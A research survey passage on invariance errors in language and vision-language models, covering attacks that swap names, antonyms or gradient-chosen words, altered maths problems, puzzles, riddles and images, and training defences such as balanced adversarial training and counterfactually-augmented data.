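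The attack can also succeed when the model's original answer is wrong. When it succeeded, BERT's original answer was exactly right 56.4% of the time, compared with 73.0% for the whole dataset. If good alterations are equally common for right and wrong answers, swapping names produces a full invariance example for roughly a quarter of questions (0.547 × 0.84 × 0.564 = 0.26). That is about half the reported success rate, but still a serious fault in a model trained to recognize unanswerable questions.

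Two comparisons suggest that the fault depends on training. With one replacement and 32 candidates, the attack's success rate was 34% on SQuAD 2.0 and 70% on the older SQuAD, which has no unanswerable questions. Under the larger search, RoBERTa, which is similar to BERT but better trained, was vulnerable on 34.5% of questions, compared with 54.7% for BERT. BERT also failed on 90.7% of the questions that RoBERTa failed on.

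### Substitutes chosen by gradient

Lists of names and antonyms limit what an attack can find. *Gradient-Based Word Substitution for Obstinate Adversarial Examples Generation in Language Models* (2023) introduces GradObstinate, which searches the model's whole vocabulary for substitutes. GradObstinate first picks the word that contributes most to the model's output. It represents this word as a vector with a 1 at the word's position in the vocabulary and 0s elsewhere, then adds random noise to the vector. It adjusts the noise by gradient descent until the model's output matches that for the original sentence. The vocabulary entry with the largest value in the vector becomes the substitute.

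Two filters are meant to ensure that the meaning has changed. The program rejects dictionary synonyms, then uses GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to check whether the two sentences are semantically similar. With ten attempts per sentence, the attack succeeded on 89% to 100% of held-out examples in five tasks. An attack that used antonyms succeeded on 0.6% to 50%.

Many of the published word substitutions produce sentences with no clear meaning. For example, "The women are doing yoga" becomes "The women are doing burg", and a question about who sculpted Chopin's tombstone becomes one about who "volunteered" it. A reader might well treat such a word as a typo and answer the question the writer probably meant.

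In other examples the sentence changes but the correct label does not. One SNLI premise describes a man aiming a gun at high altitude, and the second sentence says an Asian man is surfing. The attack replaces "Asian" with "pi". The sentences still contradict each other, so the model is right to keep its answer. The filters check whether the sentence's meaning has changed, but not whether the correct label has, which an invariance example requires. The success rates therefore don't measure how often models make invariance errors, and GPT-2 is a poor substitute for a human reader.

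The same objection applies to the finding that substitutes work across sentences and models. Replacing "people" with "async" left one model's answer unchanged for 45,946 of 47,947 SNLI sentences. The model may confuse the two words, as the paper suggests, or "people" may seldom decide the label, in which case a random word would work equally well.

GPT-3 and an early version of ChatGPT both often gave the altered questions the same answers as the originals. In two of the six published examples, though, ChatGPT replied that it didn't understand, which is a reasonable response to a question with no clear meaning.

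### How to tell invariance from inability

Later tests alter a familiar problem so that its answer changes, then compare a model's accuracy on the two versions. A drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show excessive invariance, because the new version may be harder or require a skill the model is bad at.

To separate the two explanations, one needs a third problem. Let x be the familiar problem, x′ the altered version, and u an unfamiliar problem that is as hard as x′ and needs the same skill. Excessive invariance requires all of the following:

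$$f(x)=O(x),\qquad f(x')=O(x)\neq O(x'),\qquad f(u)=O(u).$$

The model must solve the original problem, give the same answer to the altered version, x′, and solve the matched problem. A model that gives a different wrong answer to x′ has responded to the change but made a mistake.

The third condition matters most when the old answer is also an easy mistake. Suppose a model is asked to count the stripes in a famous three-stripe logo after a fourth has been added. If it answers "three", it may be relying on memory, or it may have miscounted by one. Testing it on invented logos with four similar stripes can help separate these explanations. If the model answers "three" for 30 of 100 altered famous logos and 20 of 100 invented ones, familiarity accounts for only about 10 of the 30. The problem is worse for yes-or-no questions, because the old answer is the only possible wrong answer.

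Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so a single answer is weak evidence. A better test repeats each question and compares how often the old answer appears for x′ and for u.

### Mathematics problems with a new answer

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this design. It uses 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a set of American school competition problems that language models have almost certainly seen in training. Twelve doctoral students wrote two altered versions of each problem, both with a different correct answer from the original. The original method still solves the simple version. The hard version looks almost the same as the original but needs a different and more difficult method.

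They tested 18 models without calculators or code. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at mathematics, so the errors are more informative now than the scores. These are six of the 18:

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version | Errors on hard version that repeat the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 9 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 10 of 61 |
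| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% | 5 of 77 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 14 of 169 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 13 of 171 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 18 of 251 |

Every model lost accuracy on the hard versions, but few of the errors were old answers. Across all 18 models combined, 4.3% of responses to the hard versions and 2.2% of responses to the simple ones gave the old answer. Some of those matches must be coincidences, since answers to competition problems are often small whole numbers. None of o1-mini's 14 errors on the simple versions was the old answer.

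Repeated answers make up a larger share of errors for some of the strongest models (15% for o1-mini, compared with 7% for Llama 3.1 8B) because these models make fewer errors of other kinds. Every model gave between 5 and 18 repeated answers.

A model's accuracy can drop sharply, with clear signs of memorization, even when it rarely repeats old answers. MetaMath, a model specialized for mathematics, solved 32.3% of the originals that came from MATH's published training set but only 7.3% of their simple versions, evidently because it had memorized those problems better than it had learned the methods. Yet only 13 of its 258 errors on the full set of simple versions were old answers.

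Huang and colleagues found another kind of invariance by reading the solutions. A model may take account of the new numbers but still use the old method, or assume conditions that no longer hold. In one original problem, three of ten people around a table are chosen at random, and the probability that they are all sitting together is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first and third must each sit next to the second. All three must still sit together, but if they do, the second presenter is in the middle with probability 1/3, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned only that all three must sit together and answered 1/12.

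Another problem originally asked for all the whole numbers that satisfy an equation. The hard version changes the equation and asks only for the smallest solution. o1-mini solved the new equation correctly, finding 10 and 13, but gave both numbers, as the original problem required, instead of only 10.

Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors and estimated that habits like these caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. On 56 problems, o1-mini solved at least one easier version but failed the hard one, so 40% would be about 22 problems. The margin of error is wide with a sample of 20, but the estimate suggests that models keep an old method more often than an old answer.

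The models also didn't make these errors every time. In 20 further attempts at the seating problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right half the time, and 30% of its mistakes came from treating the new condition as the old one. o1-mini solved the equation problem in 15 of 20 attempts and gave both numbers in the other five.

These results can't fully separate errors caused by invariance from errors caused by inability to solve the problem, because the hard versions require more difficult mathematics by design. The benchmark has no unfamiliar problems of the same difficulty for comparison. The simple versions partly help, because they change the answer but keep the method. The strongest models did about as well on them as on the originals.

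Huang and colleagues also showed models the original problem and its solution as an example before giving them the altered one. On the hard versions, this corrected 24 of o1-mini's answers but made 24 others wrong. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it corrected 57 and made 27 wrong. The researchers attribute the new errors to models copying a solution that no longer applies. Some of these changes are probably variation between attempts, because the same model can solve a problem once and fail it the next time.

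### Puzzles and riddles that models know well

One way to rule out inability as the reason a model fails is to make the altered problem easier than the original. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes such problems, called unpuzzles, in its benchmark. The instructions for writing them were to change a famous puzzle as little as possible so that the solution becomes trivial and, ideally, different.

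In a well-known puzzle, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third changes the state of every third one, and so on. At the end, 10 lockers are open, and explaining why takes some number theory. If only the first two people walk past, 50 are open, which is easy to work out. A model that answers "10" to this short version is repeating the answer to the well-known puzzle, since the short version requires no additional skill.

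This design can show that the error exists, but it is bad for estimating how common the error is. The instructions tell people to check that large models still give the original solution, and to try another change if the models don't. The collection therefore contains puzzles that at least some models were already known to fail, so error rates on it will be higher than on altered puzzles in general.

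In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on 149 altered versions of 25 logic puzzles. The alterations changed surface details and the solution but kept the reasoning of the original puzzles. They report that the models often confidently repeated memorized solutions or explanations that no longer fitted. Because the reasoning stayed the same, greater difficulty is an unlikely explanation for these errors, provided that the models had worked out the originals instead of remembering them.

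*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tests that last point. It compares genuine riddles with "riddle riddles", which resemble them but call for a literal answer. For example, a genuine riddle might ask what has keys but can't open a door, and the answer is a piano. If the question instead asks what has keys and *can* open a door, a key ring is a good answer. Nine language models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones.

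To check for memorization, the researchers gave the models the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asked for the rest. Models completed up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Models that completed more riddles this way also answered more genuine riddles correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

The high score on genuine riddles therefore partly reflects memory, and isn't evidence that a model can reason out such answers. This makes the gap of 34 percentage points hard to interpret as a loss of ability. The gap is more consistent with excessive invariance, because literal questions should be easy for a model that doesn't treat them as riddles. The models did reason more literally on the altered riddles than on the genuine ones, so they responded to the change at least some of the time. The accuracy figure also doesn't separate old answers from other inventive but wrong ones, and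 only the old answers meet the second condition above.

### Pictures with an extra stripe or leg

A vision language model can also rely on prior knowledge of a familiar object when the picture shows something else. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered well-known images in seven domains, including animals, logos, chess pieces and optical illusions, and asked models to count or identify what the images showed. In one image, the three-stripe Adidas logo had a fourth stripe. Average counting accuracy was 17.05%. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) reports that the models included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that each altered animal had one extra leg.

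The correct label clearly changes in these examples. Anyone who counts four stripes will agree that the answer is four, so the oracle is more reliable here than for altered MNIST digits or nonsense words. The changes are small but visible, unlike those in exact collisions from image resizing, which removes the difference before the image reaches the network.

Vo and colleagues provide some evidence that poor counting does not fully explain the low accuracy. When they removed the background from the images, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points, although the object to be counted stayed the same. The models could evidently count some of these objects, but something in the background led them to the familiar answer. *Examining Vision Language Models* reports a similar result for two open models, Qwen 2.5 VL and Kimi-VL-A3B. Prompts that directed them to particular parts of an image could remove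 the bias and help them answer correctly.

As models wrote more reasoning before answering, their counting accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell. If familiarity were the only obstacle, careful checking should have removed more of the errors, so weak counting probably contributes too. The extra stripe or leg makes the two causes especially hard to separate, because undercounting by one gives the familiar number.

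Testing models on invented logos and unfamiliar animals with the same number of parts would show how much of the error remains when a model has no memorized answer to rely on. *CounterCount* (2026) diagnoses how prior knowledge biases counting in vision-language models.

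## Training language models against both errors

Most robustness training for text teaches a model to keep its answer when synonyms replace some of the words. A ten-word sentence with five options for each word has 5¹⁰ versions, nearly ten million, and training gives all of them the original label. If some replacements change the correct answer, or if training teaches the model to give single words little weight, the model may also ignore an antonym or a "not", which would repeat the trade-off seen on MNIST.

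### What the synonym lists contain

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked the replacements that common attacks make. One attack uses WordNet, a database that lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but ignores which sense the sentence uses. For example, it may replace "recommend" with "urge" in "I highly recommend it". Of 26,600 replacements, only 20% were synonyms for the original sense, and 75% were synonyms for a different sense. Other attacks choose from a word's neighbours in a space of word vectors, or from a language model's predictions. On average, barely one in 30 of these candidates was a synonym in any sense.

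Antonyms are a particular problem because words like "hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts, so vectors learned from context place them close together. Counter-fitting corrects the vectors by moving antonyms apart, and with the corrected vectors Chiang and Lee could separate antonyms from synonyms almost perfectly. They could not do this with sentence encoders, which many attacks use as a second check on meaning, because swapping in antonyms lowered the similarity score about as much as swapping in synonyms.

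*CLINE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) found a similar weakness inside BERT. It used 9,626 triplets built from film reviews, each containing an original sentence, a version with one word replaced by a synonym, and a version with one word replaced by an antonym. Even at BERT's best layer, the vector summarizing the original sentence was closer to the synonym version's vector than to the antonym version's in only 42.4% of triplets, below the 50% expected by chance. Bad synonyms may explain part of this, since they also came from WordNet.

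### Does the trade-off appear in text?

Wang and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa before and after FreeLB, a form of adversarial training that shifts word vectors slightly instead of replacing words. One test set came from a synonym attack. The other contained small edits by people that changed the correct label. These are the accuracies before and after FreeLB:

| Model and task | Synonym attack | Label-changing edits |
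|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 88.7% → 91.9% | 89.8% → 87.7% |
| BERT, sentence pairs | 48.6% → 56.1% | 73.0% → 71.4% |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 93.9% → 95.2% | 93.0% → 92.6% |
| RoBERTa, sentence pairs | 55.1% → 58.1% | 75.2% → 74.6% |

All four results are in the direction expected from the image studies, but the losses are small. There are 488 edited film reviews, so the two drops on that set amount to about ten and two reviews.

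In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Hannah Chen, Yangfeng Ji and David Evans looked for a larger effect with stronger training. Their two main tasks were MNLI and QQP. MNLI has sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI (follows, contradicts or neither). In QQP, the model classifies pairs of Quora questions as duplicates or not.

Their sensitivity attack, which they call fickle, can replace any number of words with others that have nearby word vectors. Their invariance attack, which they call obstinate, replaces a single word with a WordNet antonym and succeeds if the model's answer stays the same. They left out the "neither" pairs in MNLI and the non-duplicate pairs in QQP, whose labels an antonym would seldom change.

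The experiments compared two defences. A2T is ordinary adversarial training with word replacements. SAFER makes random replacements from the synonym lists at every training step, and is meant to certify that no combination of listed synonyms can change the answer. On MNLI, SAFER cut the synonym attack's success against BERT from 37% to 11%, but the antonym attack's success rose from 57% to 63%. For RoBERTa, it rose from 56% to 67%. The antonym attack became more successful in all six combinations of model and dataset tested, by 2 to 11 percentage points. Smaller training batches further lowered the synonym attack's success rate and raised the antonym attack's.

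The trade-off is clear with certified training but not with A2T. After A2T, the antonym attack succeeded slightly more often against RoBERTa in both tasks but less often against BERT, by as much as 9 points in QQP. The result also depends on the type of edit. When Chen and colleagues added or removed a negation instead of swapping in an antonym, SAFER made models more vulnerable in QQP but not noticeably so in MNLI.

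The synonym lists could be part of the cause. The paper describes them as neighbours in GloVe, a standard set of word vectors. If those vectors were not counter-fitted, some lists may contain antonyms, and SAFER would directly train the model to ignore the difference between a word and its antonym.

### Pulling synonyms in and pushing antonyms away

Balanced Adversarial Training adds a contrastive loss, which acts on distances between the model's internal representations. Let x be the original input, $x_f$ a version with synonyms and $x_o$ a version with an antonym. The pairwise form of the loss is

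$$-\log f(y\mid x)+\alpha\,d(x,x_f)+\beta\max\big(0,\;m-d(x,x_o)\big),$$

where d is a distance based on the angle between two representations. (The paper omits the first minus sign.) The first term is ordinary training on the original. The second pulls the synonym version towards the original, and the third pushes the antonym version away until it is at least a margin m from it. A triplet form replaces the last two terms with

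$$\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(x,x_f)+m-d(x,x_o)\big),$$

which asks only that the antonym version be further away than the synonym version by m.

With m = 0.5, a synonym version at distance 0.3 and an antonym version at distance 0.2 give a triplet loss of 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6 before weighting. The loss reaches zero if training moves the synonym version to 0.1 and the antonym version to 0.6.

A margin of 1 worked best. Since d ranges from 0 to 1 in the paper, the maximum in each loss then has no effect. The pairwise loss becomes $\alpha\,d(x,x_f)+\beta(1-d(x,x_o))$, and the triplet loss is the same expression with equal weights. Any advantage of one loss over the other at that margin comes from the choice of weights.

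This is the reverse of the metric-learning method for MNIST, which pulled label-changing images towards the original. The table gives the success rates of the antonym attack and then the synonym attack, with the triplet form in the last column:

| Model and task | Normal training | A2T | SAFER | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 57% / 37% | 57% / 22% | 63% / 11% | 34% / 26% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 56% / 31% | 57% / 20% | 67% / 10% | 33% / 28% |
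| BERT, QQP | 45% / 21% | 36% / 15% | 50% / 5% | 16% / 16% |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 41% / 19% | 42% / 13% | 46% / 5% | 13% / 17% |

The balanced method lowers both rates in every row compared with normal training, and accuracy on unaltered inputs stays within a percentage point. However, it loses much of SAFER's protection against synonyms, so it improves the tradeoff between the two errors but doesn't eliminate it.

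The fall in antonym errors is harder to interpret because the loss contains no label for $x_o$. It trains the model to represent the altered sentence differently without indicating the right answer. QQP has only two possible answers, so a model that switches from the wrong one must give the right one. MNLI has three, so a model can defeat the attack by switching from "follows" to "neither" and still be wrong because the right answer is "contradicts".

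Replacing a word with its antonym sometimes leaves the correct label unchanged. Chen and colleagues give the example of "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", which still supports a sentence about outdoor activities if "great" becomes "bad". A model that changed its answer at every antonym would score perfectly on their test but make a sensitivity error on this example. They report no human check of how common such cases are, and they tested the method on the same kinds of swaps used in training.

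Wang and colleagues had used a similar loss a year earlier, in an extra round of general training before they trained RoBERTa on specific tasks. Their gains were smaller, averaging 1.6 points on label-changing edits and 0.5 points under the synonym attack, but people had made and labelled the edits. The contrast-set scores are slightly inflated for every model compared, because Wang and colleagues chose each model's learning rate by its score on those sets.

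### Questions without an answer

The remedy is simpler in reading comprehension, because "no answer" is the right label for most questions with a swapped name. Welbl and colleagues added such questions to BERT's training data with that label. For data augmentation they swapped names at random, and for adversarial training they searched for swaps that the current model missed.

On SQuAD 2.0, augmentation reduced the share of questions vulnerable to the attack from 54.7% to 18.9%, and adversarial training reduced it to 28.3%. The overall F1 score barely changed. The protection also extended to names absent from the training swaps, where augmentation reduced the attack's success rate from 51.7% to 20.7%. Welbl and colleagues suspect that adversarial training did less well because the model overfitted to the attacks found during training.

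With augmentation, the overall score stayed steady, but F1 rose from 76.0% to 80.7% on unanswerable questions and fell from 77.1% to 72.2% on answerable ones. The model became more likely to respond "no answer", even when the passage contained the answer. Adversarial training changed each figure by only about one point.

Augmentation helped most when the training data had a shortcut. Welbl and colleagues trained models on passages with only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single date, so a model could find it without reading the rest of the question. On test passages with several possible answers of that type, augmentation raised F1 from 63.1% to 66.6% for people, from 58.2% to 65.6% for dates and from 48.0% to 58.9% for numbers. Models trained on data without the shortcut scored 78% to 82%, so much of the gap remained.

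The training also helped against a sensitivity attack. F1 rose from 66.0% to 70.3% on the harder of two versions of Jia and Liang's passages, which contain a distracting sentence. A model that has learned to check the names in a question should be better at resisting such sentences.

Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, found a drawback to training on unanswerable questions. They compared models trained on the original SQuAD, where every question has an answer, with models trained on SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that have none. A distracting sentence lowered RoBERTa's F1 by 21 points when it was trained on SQuAD and by 27 when it was trained on SQuAD 2.0. The SQuAD 2.0 model gave fewer wrong answers, but it switched from the right answer to "no answer" on about a fifth of the questions.

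When Tran and colleagues removed that option, the second model scored 75.1% under attack, compared with 70.5% for the first. It had evidently learned to distinguish the distractor from the real answer, but used that distinction incorrectly.

They exploited this by adding a sentence that repeats most of the question but inserts "not". If the question asks which choice people leave independent, the added sentence names a different choice that they leave "not independent". Training against one error had left the three models highly vulnerable to the other. Their F1 fell by 57 to 61 points, largely because they switched to "no answer" even though the passage still contained the answer.

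### Edits made by people

Automatic swaps leave the correct label uncertain. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to make small edits to test examples by hand, usually so that the label changes. The edited versions of one example form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on it if it gets the original and every edited version right. Measuring consistency in effect estimates the exact-in-the-ball risk at a few points the experts chose and labelled. A model that fails the test has a fault, but passing is only weak evidence that it has none, since the experts can't cover the whole neighbourhood.

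On ten datasets, models scored 5 to 26 points lower on the edited examples than on the originals. BERT correctly labelled 93.8% of the original film reviews and 84.2% of the edited ones, and it was consistent on 77.8% of the sets. People scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited reviews, so the edits had not made the reviews harder to judge.

The clearest case of invariance is a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the final phrase belongs to "talks", but if it becomes "with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of such pairs. Each phrase had two plausible attachments, so the parser nearly always kept the same one when the phrase changed.

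Gardner and colleagues meant contrast sets for testing. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had already used similar edits for training. They paid online workers to rewrite film reviews so that the opposite rating applied, without unnecessary changes, and to edit either sentence of SNLI pairs to fit a new label. BERT's accuracy on SNLI depended heavily on whether training included the edits:

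| Training data | Unedited pairs | First sentence edited | Second sentence edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 unedited pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 pairs, mostly edited | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 unedited pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

Training on about 6,600 edited pairs gave higher accuracy on pairs whose first sentence had been changed than training on half a million ordinary pairs. On unedited pairs, it gave accuracy four percentage points lower than training on the same number of ordinary pairs. The film-review edits also improved accuracy on other kinds of text. With the training set held at 3,400 reviews, including the edits raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

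### Why the edits don't always help

That benefit did not extend to sentence pairs from other sources. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the same 8,300 pairs and found that it did no better on MNLI, which covers more kinds of text, than when trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) reports that BERT's MNLI accuracy rose from 54.3% to 63.5%, but it compares only with training on the unedited seed examples. Huang and colleagues also found that adding edits to the seed examples helps, and they suspect this is because a larger training set has more varied wording.

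They also ran a test that adds "and false is not true" to the second sentence, which should not change the correct answer. Models trained with the edits did worse on it than models trained on ordinary pairs, and even worse than models trained on the 1,700 seed examples. People often insert a negation to create a contradiction, so the edited data may have strengthened the models' tendency to treat any "not" as a contradiction.

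Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how correct edits can train a model to ignore words that matter. Suppose a picture shows two children eating, and the sentence "The two children are eating" is changed to "The two children are drinking". The label flips but "two" stays, so "two" now appears equally often with both labels and looks irrelevant. A model trained on many such edits may miss a change from "two" to "three", an invariance error caused by the training itself.

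In a linear model with several features that truly determine the label, Joshi and He prove that editing only some of them can be worse than editing none. If $\mu$ is the vector of average values of all these features for one class, scaled to length 1, and $\mu_1$ is the part that people edit, the edits do harm whenever

$$\|\mu_1\|^2<\frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6}\approx 0.77.$$

So under the assumptions of the model, the edits must cover more than three quarters of the signal, measured this way, before they help.

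Joshi and He's experiments on SNLI fit this. Compared with training without edited data, training RoBERTa on edits that insert words raised its accuracy on other insertions from 75% to 79%, but lowered its accuracy on edits that change a negation from 69% to 55%. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, however, training on single-word replacements improved accuracy on all four other types of edit tested. They also found that accuracy on MNLI rose with the number of edit types when the amount of training data stayed fixed.

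Variety therefore seems to matter more than making each edit minimal. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) let a language model make larger changes to film reviews while steering it towards the opposite opinion. Training on the resulting reviews improved accuracy on both familiar and new kinds of review, and in some settings worked better than training on edits made by people.
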